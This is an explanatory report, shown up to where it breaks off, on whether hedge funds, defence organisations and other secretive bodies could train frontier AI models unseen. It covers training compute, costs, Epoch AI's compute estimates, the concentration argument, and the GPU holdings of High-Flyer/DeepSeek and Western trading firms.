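# Who can train frontier AI models, and whether hedge funds, defence contractors and other secretive organisations will do so unseen

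## What frontier training takes, and who the secretive organisations are

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. A handful of companies train such models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and outsiders learn what AI can do mostly from the products these companies sell and the documents they publish. Hedge funds and other trading firms, defence contractors, defence ministries and intelligence agencies also have money and technical staff, and they have strong reasons to keep their work secret. Could one of them train a model as capable as those of the leading public developers while publishing nothing, and would anyone outside know if it did?

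Both questions depend on what training a frontier model requires: specialised chips, the electricity to run them, data, engineers and a working knowledge of the methods.

### How developers make a frontier model

Frontier models are made by deep learning, in which a network of simple numerical units learns from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote for the task. When the network's output is wrong, an algorithm slightly adjusts the strengths of the connections between the units. These strengths are called the model's weights, or parameters, and are stored in a file. Anyone with a copy of the file and enough hardware can run the model.

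The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes frontier training in stages. Developers first collect and clean a very large body of data, much of it from the internet. In pre-training, they train the model on billions or trillions of examples, from which it gains broad knowledge. This stage uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for weeks or months. Post-training then refines the model through methods that include fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, specialised set of data, and reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards some outputs and penalises others. The reward may reflect human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, an automatic check that the answer is right.

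Running a finished model, which developers call inference, also takes computing power. Inference has grown in importance because newer "reasoning" models work through long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. Serving a mass market requires a lot of it. OpenAI has around a billion users, and inference took roughly half of its computing power in 2025, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute whose estimates underlie much of what outsiders know about chips and training runs. A firm that built a model only for its own staff would avoid most of this inference.

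### Compute, and the other ingredients

Compute, the computing power used to train or run a model, is the easiest ingredient to measure. Training runs are usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single arithmetic step such as an addition or multiplication. Stocks of chips are usually measured in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips (a 2022 design) that would have the same peak speed. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) uses a peak speed of 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers for the H100. Google's TPUv7 chip is about 2.3 times as fast, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*.

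A training run of 10^26 FLOP, the size at which some laws begin to apply, needs about 3.5 million chip-days on H100s, or 100,000 H100s for 35 days. This assumes that each chip averages a third of its peak speed, and so performs about 2.8 × 10^19 FLOP a day. The peak is about 10^15 FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers, which many developers have used for training. No run keeps its chips at their peak, and *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes 15 to 35 per cent of it for pre-training. The largest run in Epoch AI's public summary, for the model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Newer runs are probably larger, but developers of closed models have disclosed little since early 2025.

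The chips are scarce. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* reports that one company, TSMC, makes nearly all of the most advanced ones, mostly in Taiwan, and that the heads of most major AI companies have publicly said they want more than they can get. Chips and the computing time to run them make up 54 to 62 per cent of spending at the leading AI companies for which a breakdown exists. Each chip draws around 1,000 watts, so 100,000 of them need about 100 megawatts before cooling and other overheads.

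A newcomer also has to catch up with training runs that keep growing. According to the November 2026 figures in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and the cost about 3.5-fold. A gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build. If the trend held, frontier runs would use about 25 times as much compute when it opened as when construction began.

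Engineers and methods are harder to count. The skills involved include building systems that spread work across many machines, managing clusters of them and programming the chips at a low level (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, 2022). The methods are the mix of data, the design of the network and the many settings of the training process. Finding methods that work costs more than using them. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and Denain and Wu estimate that only about a tenth of this went to the final training runs of released models. At two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, the share was about 23 and 12 per cent respectively. The rest went to experiments, artificial training data and models that were never released. In principle, a follower who learns what works can skip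 much of this spending. MiniMax's higher share fits that idea but Z.ai's does not, so the evidence from these three companies leaves the question open.

### The organisations

Five developers stand out for the compute they use. The estimates below are Epoch AI's for December 2025, and several of the ranges overlap, so the order is uncertain.

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use (90% range) | Main source of the chips |
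|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19) | Cloud providers: Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million (1.01–2.55) | Its parent, Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million (0.84–1.72) | Cloud providers: Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million (0.61–1.64) | Its parent, Meta |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million (0.55–0.70) | Its own data centres |

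OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the chips they use. They rent them from cloud providers, companies that run data centres and sell computing time. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and all of them except Meta run cloud businesses. A secretive organisation can also rent chips to avoid the two-year wait for a data centre, but the provider will know how many it is using, even if it doesn't know what the organisation is training.

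Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) concludes that the five leading developers together probably had less than half of all AI compute at the end of 2025. Likely users of the rest include smaller developers of language models, people running open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download), and companies that use AI to generate images or recommend products, but nobody has a full breakdown. Some of the remaining compute could be used for an undisclosed project, but that is not evidence that one exists.

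People often call any secretive firm that trades by computer a "hedge fund". Strictly, a hedge fund invests money raised from outside clients, such as pension funds and wealthy individuals, and charges them fees. A market maker stands ready both to buy and to sell a security and earns the small gap between its two prices. A proprietary trader bets its own capital and keeps the gains. One company may combine these businesses. Jane Street, for example, spends heavily on AI computing. Its *Trading. Research. Tech* describes it as one of the world's largest market makers, and MIT CSAIL's *Jane Street* also mentions a thriving proprietary trading business. Wolinsky's *Debunking the Myth* points out that it is not a hedge fund. The difference matters because a hedge fund's managers may have to justify a billion-dollar computing bill to clients who can withdraw their money, whereas a proprietary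 firm answers to its owners.

Defence contractors, such as Lockheed Martin and Palantir, build weapons, software and other systems for armed forces. Defence ministries buy from them and also run their own laboratories and classified networks. Intelligence agencies, such as the US National Security Agency, gather and analyse other people's communications and publish very little about how they do it. Officials and contractors who reveal classified work can go to prison. Trading firms, by contrast, hide their methods because profits shrink once rivals copy them, and they rely on employment contracts and trade-secret law to do so.

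These organisations have little reason to announce a model. Ganguli and colleagues, who worked at Anthropic, listed prestige alongside profit and scientific curiosity as motives for building large models, because a model advertises its maker, attracts researchers and helps to sell other services. They saw this motive in the announcements that companies in Israel, China, South Korea and elsewhere made about a year after OpenAI's GPT-3. A trading firm also wants profit but has little use for the publicity, except perhaps in recruiting, where it competes with AI companies for the same engineers.

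### What an organisation can hide

An organisation can conceal that a model exists, acknowledge the model but conceal what it can do, or let anyone use it but conceal how it was made.

Public statistics miss any model whose existence is kept secret. Epoch AI counts only large models that developers have publicly announced, so a count of zero for trading firms could mean either that they train none or that they haven't announced any.

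Capabilities can stay hidden even at closely watched companies. In 2025 an experimental OpenAI model solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems at the level of a human gold medallist. OpenAI had not released the model, so outsiders knew it was very good at these problems but could not test what else it could do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* singles out such internal models, which a company uses but does not offer to others, as an area where the public and policymakers know especially little.

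The owner may not know what its model can do either. Ganguli and colleagues showed that a model's overall performance improves predictably with scale, but particular skills can appear abruptly. In the GPT-3 family, models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit additions right less than 1 per cent of the time; the figure was 8 per cent at 13 billion parameters and 80 per cent at 175 billion. Because such a model accepts any input, an ability can go unnoticed until somebody asks for it. A trading firm that tested its model only on market questions might not discover that it was also good at hacking.

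Many companies that sell access to their models keep their training methods secret, but outsiders can sometimes infer part of what is withheld. Where developers had disclosed too little, Epoch AI estimated the training compute of language models from their scores on benchmarks, the field's standard tests. This works only for models that outsiders can test, so it can't be used on a model that an organisation keeps entirely internal.

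### What "comparable" means

"As capable as the public leaders" is clear enough for a general model, one that can write, program, solve mathematical problems and operate a computer. Testers run the models on many benchmarks and compare the results. The Epoch Capabilities Index, for example, combines such results into a single number.

A specialised model does one job. A price predictor, for instance, uses recent trades, orders and news to estimate what a price will be some seconds or days later. Predictors are hard to compare, because firms keep them secret and the closest thing to a score is trading profit, which depends on much else. Even the best predictor in the world may be unable to write a sentence, so a trading firm could well be ahead of every AI company at this task without having anything that resembles a frontier model. A report that a firm "trains its own AI" is therefore little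 evidence, by itself, that it is training a frontier model.

Outsiders also cannot tell from a firm's large stock of chips which kind of model it is building. Meta's recommender systems, which choose posts and advertisements for its users, are large transformers, the same network design used in language models. Epoch AI cites outside estimates that these systems used about half of Meta's AI compute in mid-2025.

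Fine-tuning also makes it harder to tell a specialised model from a general one. The makers of *AI Dungeon*, a fantasy role-playing game, fine-tuned GPT-3 for the game, and players soon found inputs that made it discuss any subject. Ganguli and colleagues observed that a product that seemed to have one use had the full range of GPT-3's abilities. A general model that a bank or a ministry has adapted to a single task may still be just as general.

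### Four views

People hold roughly four views on what secretive organisations will do. The first is that the cost of chips, power and talent will keep frontier training with a few firms. The second is that trading firms will train comparable models in private, because they have the money and can profit from a small edge. The third is that finance and defence organisations will buy or download general models and adapt them, because that brings most of the benefit at a fraction of the cost. The fourth is that most of the hidden capability is inside the leading developers, in models that they use but have not released.

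## The view that frontier training will stay with a few firms

On this view, the firms that train frontier models today will remain the only ones that do. More compute makes a model more capable, compute requires capital, and investors and lenders supply capital to firms that already earn money from their models. A newcomer with a better training method gains little, because the leaders can copy the method and use it on machines they already have while the newcomer is still building a data centre.

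The economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra made an early version of this case in a study that Economic Policy's *AI monopolies* summarises. They warned that the market for the most advanced models could become extremely concentrated, citing data as well as compute. Established firms gathered text from the web while it was freely available, but by the time of the study an estimated 79 per cent of major US news sites had blocked OpenAI's crawler, the program that collects pages. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on the online forum LessWrong, has estimated the capital needed.

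### More compute, more capable models

Compute and capability are closely enough related for Epoch AI to estimate a closed model's training compute from its benchmark scores. In a test on models with known training compute, which varied about fiftyfold, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

The relation is this close only among models made in similar ways. Epoch AI left less efficient older models out of the calculation, and it does not use the method on reasoning models. A larger model can also perform worse than a smaller one. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 to general disappointment, and in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI says he believes OpenAI itself thought the model was worse at coding than a smaller one from Anthropic. Reasoning methods have also sped up progress. According to Epoch AI, the best score on the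 Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year since those methods appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without them.

People who hold the concentration view can accept all this. The leading developers all adopted reasoning methods soon after OpenAI introduced them, and once everyone has a method, the firm with the most compute can get the most from it.

### The price of entry

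In *Musings on AI Companies of 2025-2026* (June 2025), Nesov estimated, for each of three years, what it cost to build a computing system large enough for frontier training.

| Year | Training system | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 100,000 H100 chips | $5–7 billion |
| 2025 | 100,000 GB200 chips | $7–11 billion |
| 2026 | 400,000 GB200 or similar chips | $35–45 billion |

The GB200 is a newer Nvidia chip, equivalent to about 2.5 H100s. The 2026 system is OpenAI's Stargate Abilene site, which needs a gigawatt of power. Its chips also need liquid cooling, so a developer can't simply put them in an older building. Nesov estimated that the building work would take nine months or more, and installing the chips another two or three.

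Older chips are a poor substitute for newer ones, even in large numbers. Very fast links let a group of chips work almost as a single large chip, but an H100 server links only eight chips this way, while a GB200 rack links 72. A reasoning model too big for one such group, or for a few of them, produces text much more slowly. This slows training as well as use, because reinforcement learning requires the model to write out huge numbers of attempted answers. A firm with many H100s might therefore be worse placed than its total in H100-equivalents suggests.

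The leading developers raise this much money because of their sales. Josh You and Lynette Bye report in *An update on AI's most important number* (2026) that OpenAI's annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) rose from $13 billion in August 2025 to over $40 billion a year later. Anthropic's rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025, then more than tripled in three months. Epoch AI considers this last rate almost certainly unsustainable, since it would mean roughly 80-fold growth in a year.

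Investors will also lend against revenue that a developer has not yet earned. Anthropic announced a $50 billion building programme in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind the programme. Investors committed $34.5 billion to buy Google chips, which Anthropic will lease for five years, and lent about $15.2 billion to build five data centres. Broadcom, which supplies the chips jointly with Google, agreed to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of the chip debt if Anthropic stops paying, and Google gave similar support on the data centres. Investors accepted 5.75 per cent interest on most of the debt that Broadcom supported. They wanted 8.5 per cent on the other $4.5 billion of chip debt, which has no such support and is repaid last.

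Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to limit the leading developers in the near term. A newcomer would find it harder to borrow as they do. Anthropic had fast-growing sales and two large suppliers that stood to gain from its expansion, but a firm with no customers for its models would need its own cash or a guarantor.

Nesov doubted that a better method would let a start-up get round these barriers. One example was Safe Superintelligence, which had raised $2 billion and was rumoured to be working on models that keep learning while in use. Even if the method worked, the start-up would have to raise $35–45 billion and then spend at least a year building. Meanwhile its rivals would probably hear of the idea or find it themselves, as they did with OpenAI's first reasoning model, and could apply it at once on machines already running. Nesov thought the start-up would more likely gain access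 to a larger company's compute, or be bought.

This part of the argument applies less well to an organisation that publishes and sells nothing. Rivals can't study a product they have never seen, and they may not know there is anything to look for. But they can still make the same discovery independently, and well-funded teams working on the same problems often do.

### How the 2025 forecast has fared

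In June 2025 Nesov counted five companies with frontier training compute that were trying to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most mental work): Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. Nesov expected Google and OpenAI to stay in the group in 2026, thought it plausible that the others would, and knew of no other contender.

The list has held up. Epoch AI's estimates of compute use, published in September 2026, covered the same five developers, with xAI now called SpaceXAI. This is only moderately strong evidence, because Epoch AI chose developers it already knew to be large. In May it had noted that it knew little about Amazon's and Microsoft's own frontier work, which might use a lot of compute. If work at companies that large can go uncounted, a secret project could too.

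Nesov's estimate of the cost was also about right. Epoch AI estimates that the site Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, cost $35 billion for about 1.1 gigawatts.

Nesov was too doubtful about the smaller members of the group. In mid-2025 it was unclear whether Anthropic, Meta or xAI would have a gigawatt site in time. Since then, according to Epoch AI, New Carlisle, Meta's Prometheus and a Microsoft site in Atlanta have each been the world's largest AI data centre for a while. By November 2026 the largest known was SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, with about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Nesov gave a Chinese company only a tiny chance of keeping up, and only if Huawei solved its chip shortage. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 per cent of Colossus 2's capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

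SpaceXAI has since started renting out its compute. In spring 2026 it agreed to rent Anthropic all of its older site, Colossus 1, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. Google later became a customer too. Compute has moved towards the developer whose revenue was growing fastest, as the concentration view predicts. But the Anthropic deal also shows that an organisation willing to pay enough can get a very large number of working chips without building a data centre.

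### How much of the world's compute the leaders use

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that OpenAI had the computing power of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. It worked from OpenAI's disclosure that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at that time, up from 0.6 a year earlier and 0.2 the year before that. An H100 draws about 1,450 watts, including its share of the server and other equipment, so 1.9 gigawatts would run about 1.3 million of them. A GB200 draws about 2,090 watts but does much more computation, so a fleet made up only of GB200s would equal 2.3 million H100s. OpenAI has a mixture of chips, and Epoch AI reached its estimate by assuming that this resembles the mixture Nvidia was selling at the time.

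The main doubt is whether the 1.9 gigawatts covers only computing equipment or also includes cooling and other overheads. If it includes them, the true number of chips is lower. As a check, Epoch AI also estimated the number of chips from the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing in 2025, and got 1.64 million.

The figure for Anthropic is less well supported. It rests largely on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts, about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity. Yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42 per cent as much as OpenAI on compute in 2025. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, or paid less for its chips. Epoch AI was fairly confident that Anthropic's total exceeded 1 million H100-equivalents, because New Carlisle alone had around half a million and Anthropic also rented chips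 elsewhere. For Google and Meta, it had to guess how much of the parent company's compute went to the frontier laboratory, and assumed roughly half for each.

The world total is uncertain as well. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but not all of them were running. If chips take three months to install, 16 million were in operation, and if they take six, 12 million were. OpenAI's share was therefore between 10 and 15 per cent. The central estimates that Epoch AI published in September add up to 6.1 million for the five developers together, which is 38 per cent of the higher world total and 51 per cent of the lower one. The five therefore probably used less than half.

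The leading firms' share of the world's compute may grow. Epoch AI considered a case in which OpenAI and Anthropic start with a combined 20 per cent and quadruple their compute each year, while the world total triples. Their share then grows by a third annually, reaching 47 per cent after three years and 84 per cent after five, which Epoch AI gives as roughly 80. It would pass 100 per cent in the sixth year, so its growth must slow before then.

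Epoch AI calls this a naïve illustration, and small changes to its assumptions greatly alter the result. If the two firms grew 3.5-fold a year instead of fourfold, their share after five years would be 43 per cent. If they began at 15 per cent, the bottom of Epoch AI's range, it would be 63 per cent.

Data from later in 2026 are broadly consistent with this view. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter, and its spending has been growing fourfold a year, against threefold for OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. Both rates are faster than the 2.5-fold annual growth in the computing power of chips sold each quarter to all buyers. The comparison is rough because some of the extra spending went on higher prices. The hourly price of renting a chip rose by about 30 per cent in the first months of 2026.

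Once the leaders use most of the world's compute, they can expand only as fast as the industry makes chips. Epoch AI calculates that keeping up fourfold growth would then mean more than doubling the world's investment in AI infrastructure every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. In *Slowdown After 2028*, Nesov expects training compute to grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029 than it did in 2025. A newcomer that waited until then would be competing with leaders who were expanding more slowly, but a competitive system would cost far more than it does now.

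### What a training run costs, and who has done one

A training run costs much less than the system it runs on, because it occupies the system for only a few months. Denain and Wu assume renting an H100-class chip costs $1.50 to $3 an hour. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 84 million chip-hours, so it would cost $126 million to $252 million. Grok 4, with five times the compute, would have cost $630 million to $1.3 billion.

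Dror Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which charts Epoch AI's cost data to July 2026, puts the most expensive known training run in the hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4. These figures count wear on the hardware plus electricity, so they are lower than the cost of renting the hardware.

The newest runs have probably cost more, but their developers have not said how much. If costs have kept growing 3.5-fold a year since Grok 4 came out in July 2025, a frontier run in mid-2026 cost between $2 billion and $4 billion at rental prices. Another rough calculation gives a similar figure, since three months' use of a $40 billion site that lasts four years is worth $2.5 billion.

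Some earlier forecasts were higher. According to *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in 2024 that developers would probably spend close to $1 billion on a single training run that year and up to $10 billion within the following two years. No published figure confirms either amount, and OpenAI spent only about $500 million in 2024 on the final training runs of all the models it released. The paper projected that the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. It also found that staff made up 29 to 49 per cent of the cost of developing a frontier model, and energy no more than 6 per cent, according to Epoch AI's summary.

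Epoch AI's list of models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, which ends in mid-2025, has 33 entries from 12 developers. Another 22 models might belong on it. Most of the developers are AI companies or large technology firms, but one is Aramco, the Saudi oil company. An organisation outside the AI industry can evidently do a training run of this size, which would cost about $13–25 million at the same rental prices. But Grok 4 used fifty times as much compute, and a model trained with 10^25 FLOP would no longer count as frontier on compute alone.

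Far fewer developers are known to have passed 10^26 FLOP. xAI's Grok 3 is the only model listed at that size with a well-supported figure. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 is listed at 1.5 × 10^26, but Epoch AI marks the number as speculative. GPT-4.5 is listed at 6.4 × 10^25, though Nesov thought it might have taken about 3 × 10^26, nearly five times as much. The true number of developers past 10^26 is probably higher than the documented one. By the end of 2025, each of the five leading developers had enough chips to perform 10^26 FLOP in less than a week if it had used them all at once.

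Many more organisations will train models above 10^26 FLOP, and Epoch AI projects over 200 such models by 2030. But if frontier training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, the largest training run will by then use thousands of times as much compute as a 10^26 run.

### The compute and the developers outside the top five

The simplest objection to the concentration view is that organisations other than the leading developers have a lot of compute. If 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025 and the five leading developers used 6.1 million, others had about 10 million. A training run of 10^26 FLOP would occupy 1 per cent of those chips for five weeks. A system like Stargate Abilene, with about a million H100-equivalents, would need a tenth of those 10 million. This was enough compute for another frontier developer, although much of it was already in use and scattered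 over many sites.

A private developer would also need less compute than the leaders' totals suggest, because it would have no mass market to serve. OpenAI used half of its compute for inference. The rest comes to somewhat under 0.9 million H100-equivalents, which covered many experiments as well as the final training runs.

Another objection is that the number of developers has grown quickly. *Artificial Intelligence markets*, by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), counts 47 developers of language models in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024. Over the same period, the number of active models rose from 22 to 453. The paper describes the market for models as more open than the markets for chips and cloud computing.

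Most of the 47 are not at the frontier. The OECD identifies the best model available at each price, and only eight developers have one of these models, up from two about three years earlier. Not all eight have one of the most capable models overall, because a cheap and fairly weak model qualifies if nothing better sells for the same price. The measure could also leave out a very capable model that costs slightly more than a better rival. And since it relies on the prices developers charge for access, it can't include a model that an organisation built only for itself.

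The OECD found that the leaders change often, with most models holding a leading position for only a few months. This counts against the idea that one or two firms have already won, but it is weaker evidence against the claim that a small group will keep exchanging the lead. The OECD also expects the risks from concentrated chips, data and skills to grow.

Some developers get close to the frontier with far less money than the leading firms. Z.ai spent $216 million on compute for research and development in the year to mid-2025, about 4 per cent of what OpenAI spent in 2024. In October 2026 its GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model at hacking tasks, six to seven months behind the best closed models. An organisation content to be half a year behind could therefore spend much less than the $35–45 billion that Nesov calculated for a system at the frontier.

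Capital for frontier training also depends less on revenue from models than the concentration view implies. Google and Meta pay for it largely out of advertising and their other businesses, and xAI bought its first large cluster with investors' money before it had much to sell. Nesov described the barrier as nearly insurmountable for companies without impressive achievements in AI, but such achievements matter most to companies that have to persuade investors. An organisation that spends its own profits doesn't have to do that, though it still needs to find the chips and the people to use them. Even then it may not reach the frontier. Meta's AI laboratory had around a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, but in May 2026 Epoch AI described Meta as still spending heavily to catch up.

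## The view that trading firms will train comparable models in private

The largest trading firms already have several things a newcomer to frontier training would need. They earn billions of dollars a year and can spend the money without persuading outside investors. They own or rent tens of thousands of AI chips, employ mathematicians and engineers who build predictive models for a living, and routinely keep their methods secret. There is also a precedent in High-Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund that created DeepSeek, whose open-weight models are among the strongest released.

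Jane Street is the richest example. It earned $39.6 billion in trading revenue in 2025, a Wall Street record, with only 3,500 employees, according to Bloomberg's *Jane Street Snatches Wall Street Crown With Record-Breaking Haul* (2026). In the first quarter of 2026 it made a profit of $10.3 billion, while OpenAI lost $6.95 billion, according to Blockworks' column *Trading toward AGI* (June 2026). Some of this profit came from a rise in the value of its shares in private companies, including Anthropic, and Jane Street can't spend those gains until it sells the shares.

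High-Flyer's history is better evidence that trading firms will train such models than that they will do so in secret.

### High-Flyer's chips

High-Flyer began in 2015 and became the only Chinese fund of its type to manage more than 100 billion yuan (about $14 billion), according to the Hong Kong financial site Finet. Most of that was clients' money. The fund set up an AI company in 2019. Its first computing cluster, Fire-Flyer 1, had 1,100 GPUs (graphics processors, the most common kind of AI chip) and cost nearly 200 million yuan (about $30 million). A year later it spent 1 billion yuan on Fire-Flyer 2, which had about 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, the generation before the H100.

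Eduardo Baptista of Reuters found that both clusters were running long before the United States banned exports of the A100 to China in September 2022.

DeepSeek's engineers later described the design of the second cluster in *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi and colleagues, 2024). They chose a cheaper version of the A100 that plugs into ordinary servers, because many popular deep-learning models in 2021 had fewer than a billion parameters and needed little memory. This version did 83 per cent as much arithmetic as the one in Nvidia's own servers, and each server cost 60 per cent as much. The whole cluster cost about half as much as Nvidia's equivalent.

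The cheaper design's weak point was slower communication between chips, which must keep combining the adjustments each one calculates as they train a model together. The team wrote software that combined the adjustments on the servers' ordinary processors while the AI chips kept working. When large language models arrived, the team added fast links between pairs of chips. A trading firm had bought the cluster for small models, and its engineers adapted it for early work on large ones.

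High-Flyer reports on its website that Fire-Flyer 2 ran 1.35 million tasks in one year, using 56.74 million GPU-hours. The average was 42 GPU-hours per task, so most of the tasks were probably small experiments. Even allowing for the A100's lower speed, the total was roughly six times the computation that DeepSeek later needed for the final training of its model V3.

Few people noticed High-Flyer's clusters. *The Madness of High-Flyer* (May 2023), from the Chinese business publication 暗涌Waves, described the fund as a hidden AI giant and cited an estimate that at most five companies in China had more than 10,000 GPUs. But High-Flyer had not hidden the clusters, and Baptista pieced together much of their history from the fund's own websites and its accounts on WeChat, the Chinese messaging service.

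### DeepSeek's models and what they cost

In the first half of 2023, High-Flyer named its new language-model organisation DeepSeek and announced that it would pursue human-level AI. Liang Wenfeng, who led the fund and founded DeepSeek, seems to have kept to that aim. Feng (2026), in *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's surprising philosophy revealed in leak*, reports on a transcript in which Liang puts an ultimate goal in AI ahead of short-term gains.

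DeepSeek released its V2 model in May 2024. According to Finet's summary of the launch, V2 performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, at 1 per cent of the price of GPT-4. V3, released that December, is a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many smaller networks and sends each piece of text through only a few of them. It has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion at a time, so it needs far less arithmetic than its size suggests.

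The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives an unusually full account of V3's training cost. DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) with 2,048 H800 chips, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. The run took 2.788 million chip-hours, or just under two months, which comes to $5.576 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 performed about as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which were among the best closed models of the time.

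DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure covers only the official training run, not its earlier research or its experiments with designs, methods and data. If that run used 12 to 23 per cent of the company's research compute, as final runs did at Z.ai and MiniMax, DeepSeek's total bill for computing time would have been $24 million to $46 million, excluding salaries.

An outside calculation supports the figure for the run itself. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses standard formulas to estimate that training a model of V3's size should take 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP and about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to the 2.8 million that DeepSeek reported. Although V3 was cheap for its quality, its cost was in line with what was already known about training.

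DeepSeek's success with V3 and a reasoning model called R1 set off a worldwide sell-off of technology shares in early 2025. DeepSeek released its V4 models in 2026. The larger one, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters, uses 49 billion of them for each token, and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token, so the main training stage would have needed roughly 10^25 FLOP, three times as much as V3 and a fiftieth of Grok 4's total.

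Even so, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) puts the model only about three to six months behind the frontier in reasoning, based on standard benchmarks comparing it with GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. V4-Pro also trailed Gemini on general knowledge and was slightly worse than the best closed models at agent tasks. These are DeepSeek's own assessments, and they predate newer models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026.

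### A precedent for publishing

High-Flyer, a hedge fund with 10,000 chips in 2021, went on to produce a leading model developer, DeepSeek, but did not do so in secret. Few developers have disclosed as much as DeepSeek, which published the weights of V3 and V4 along with long technical papers on how it trained them. It also published the design of High-Flyer's cluster and the software that schedules work on it.

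DeepSeek also differs from the kind of firm this view predicts, which would build a model for its own trading and therefore want to keep it private. DeepSeek is separate from the fund, sells access to its models and pursues general AI for its own sake.

DeepSeek is therefore good evidence that a trading firm can do this, but it offers little guidance on how many have done it quietly.

Trading profits also stopped being enough to fund DeepSeek, which used to turn down outside investors because it had all the money it needed. In 2026 it raised money twice within six months, according to *梁文锋下山，DeepSeek在找什么？*, a November 2026 article on the Chinese technology site TMTPost. The first round, in June, brought in about 51 billion yuan, including 20 billion from Liang personally and about 10 billion from the internet company Tencent. The second round exceeded 100 billion yuan. The two rounds total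 more than $21 billion, at seven yuan to the dollar.

TMTPost attributes the change to the cost of funding research and serving users at the same time. DeepSeek raised its prices in August, when it released the final version of V4-Pro. It reportedly plans to train its next model, V5, on Huawei chips and release it in 2027.

A richer trading firm with no users to serve might not need outside investors. The two rounds together equal a little over half of Jane Street's 2025 trading revenue. But High-Flyer's example suggests that staying near the frontier costs much more than getting there once.

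### The chips, contracts and data centres of Western firms

Several trading firms in the United States and Europe now have far more computing power than High-Flyer had in 2021. *The GPU and compute stacks of major quant trading firms, ranked* (McMurray, October 2026) collects what the firms say about their chips on their websites and in job advertisements. *Millennium & Point72 adding data centre expertise* (Butcher, 2026) looks at which firms have their own data centres. The table combines these accounts with reports of individual contracts.

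| Firm | Chips, as the firm describes them | Reported cloud suppliers | Data centres for its own use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jane Street | "Tens of thousands of high-end GPUs" | CoreWeave ($6 billion), Crusoe (about $13 billion) | Texas; 15-year lease in Oklahoma |
| XTX Markets | "Over 25,000 GPUs" | None listed | Building one in Kajaani, Finland |
| Hudson River Trading | "Larger than most national labs" | CoreWeave (several billion dollars), Lambda, Google, Amazon | Inside a mountain in Norway |
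| Jump Trading | "Thousands of GPUs and TPUs" | None listed | Three |
| Citadel Securities | No figure | Google | Probably none |

Trading firms' descriptions of their computing hardware come from recruiters and marketing staff, and most don't identify the type of chip. XTX, a British firm, gives the clearest number: 25,000 chips, up from 20,000 in 2024. If they were all H100s, they would equal 4 per cent of the compute that SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five leading developers, was using at the end of 2025. If they were all GB200s, they would equal about 10 per cent.

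Jane Street has the fastest known growth in computing power of any trading firm. In April 2026 it agreed to spend $6 billion on computing time from CoreWeave, an AI cloud provider. It also bought $1 billion of CoreWeave's shares. The Next Web's *Jane Street commits $6 billion to CoreWeave* (2026) reports that the deal includes Nvidia's newest chips, Vera Rubin. In May Ron Minsky, Jane Street's co-head of technology, said the firm expected to go from tens of thousands of GPUs to hundreds of thousands soon, and was aiming for ten times as much computing power.

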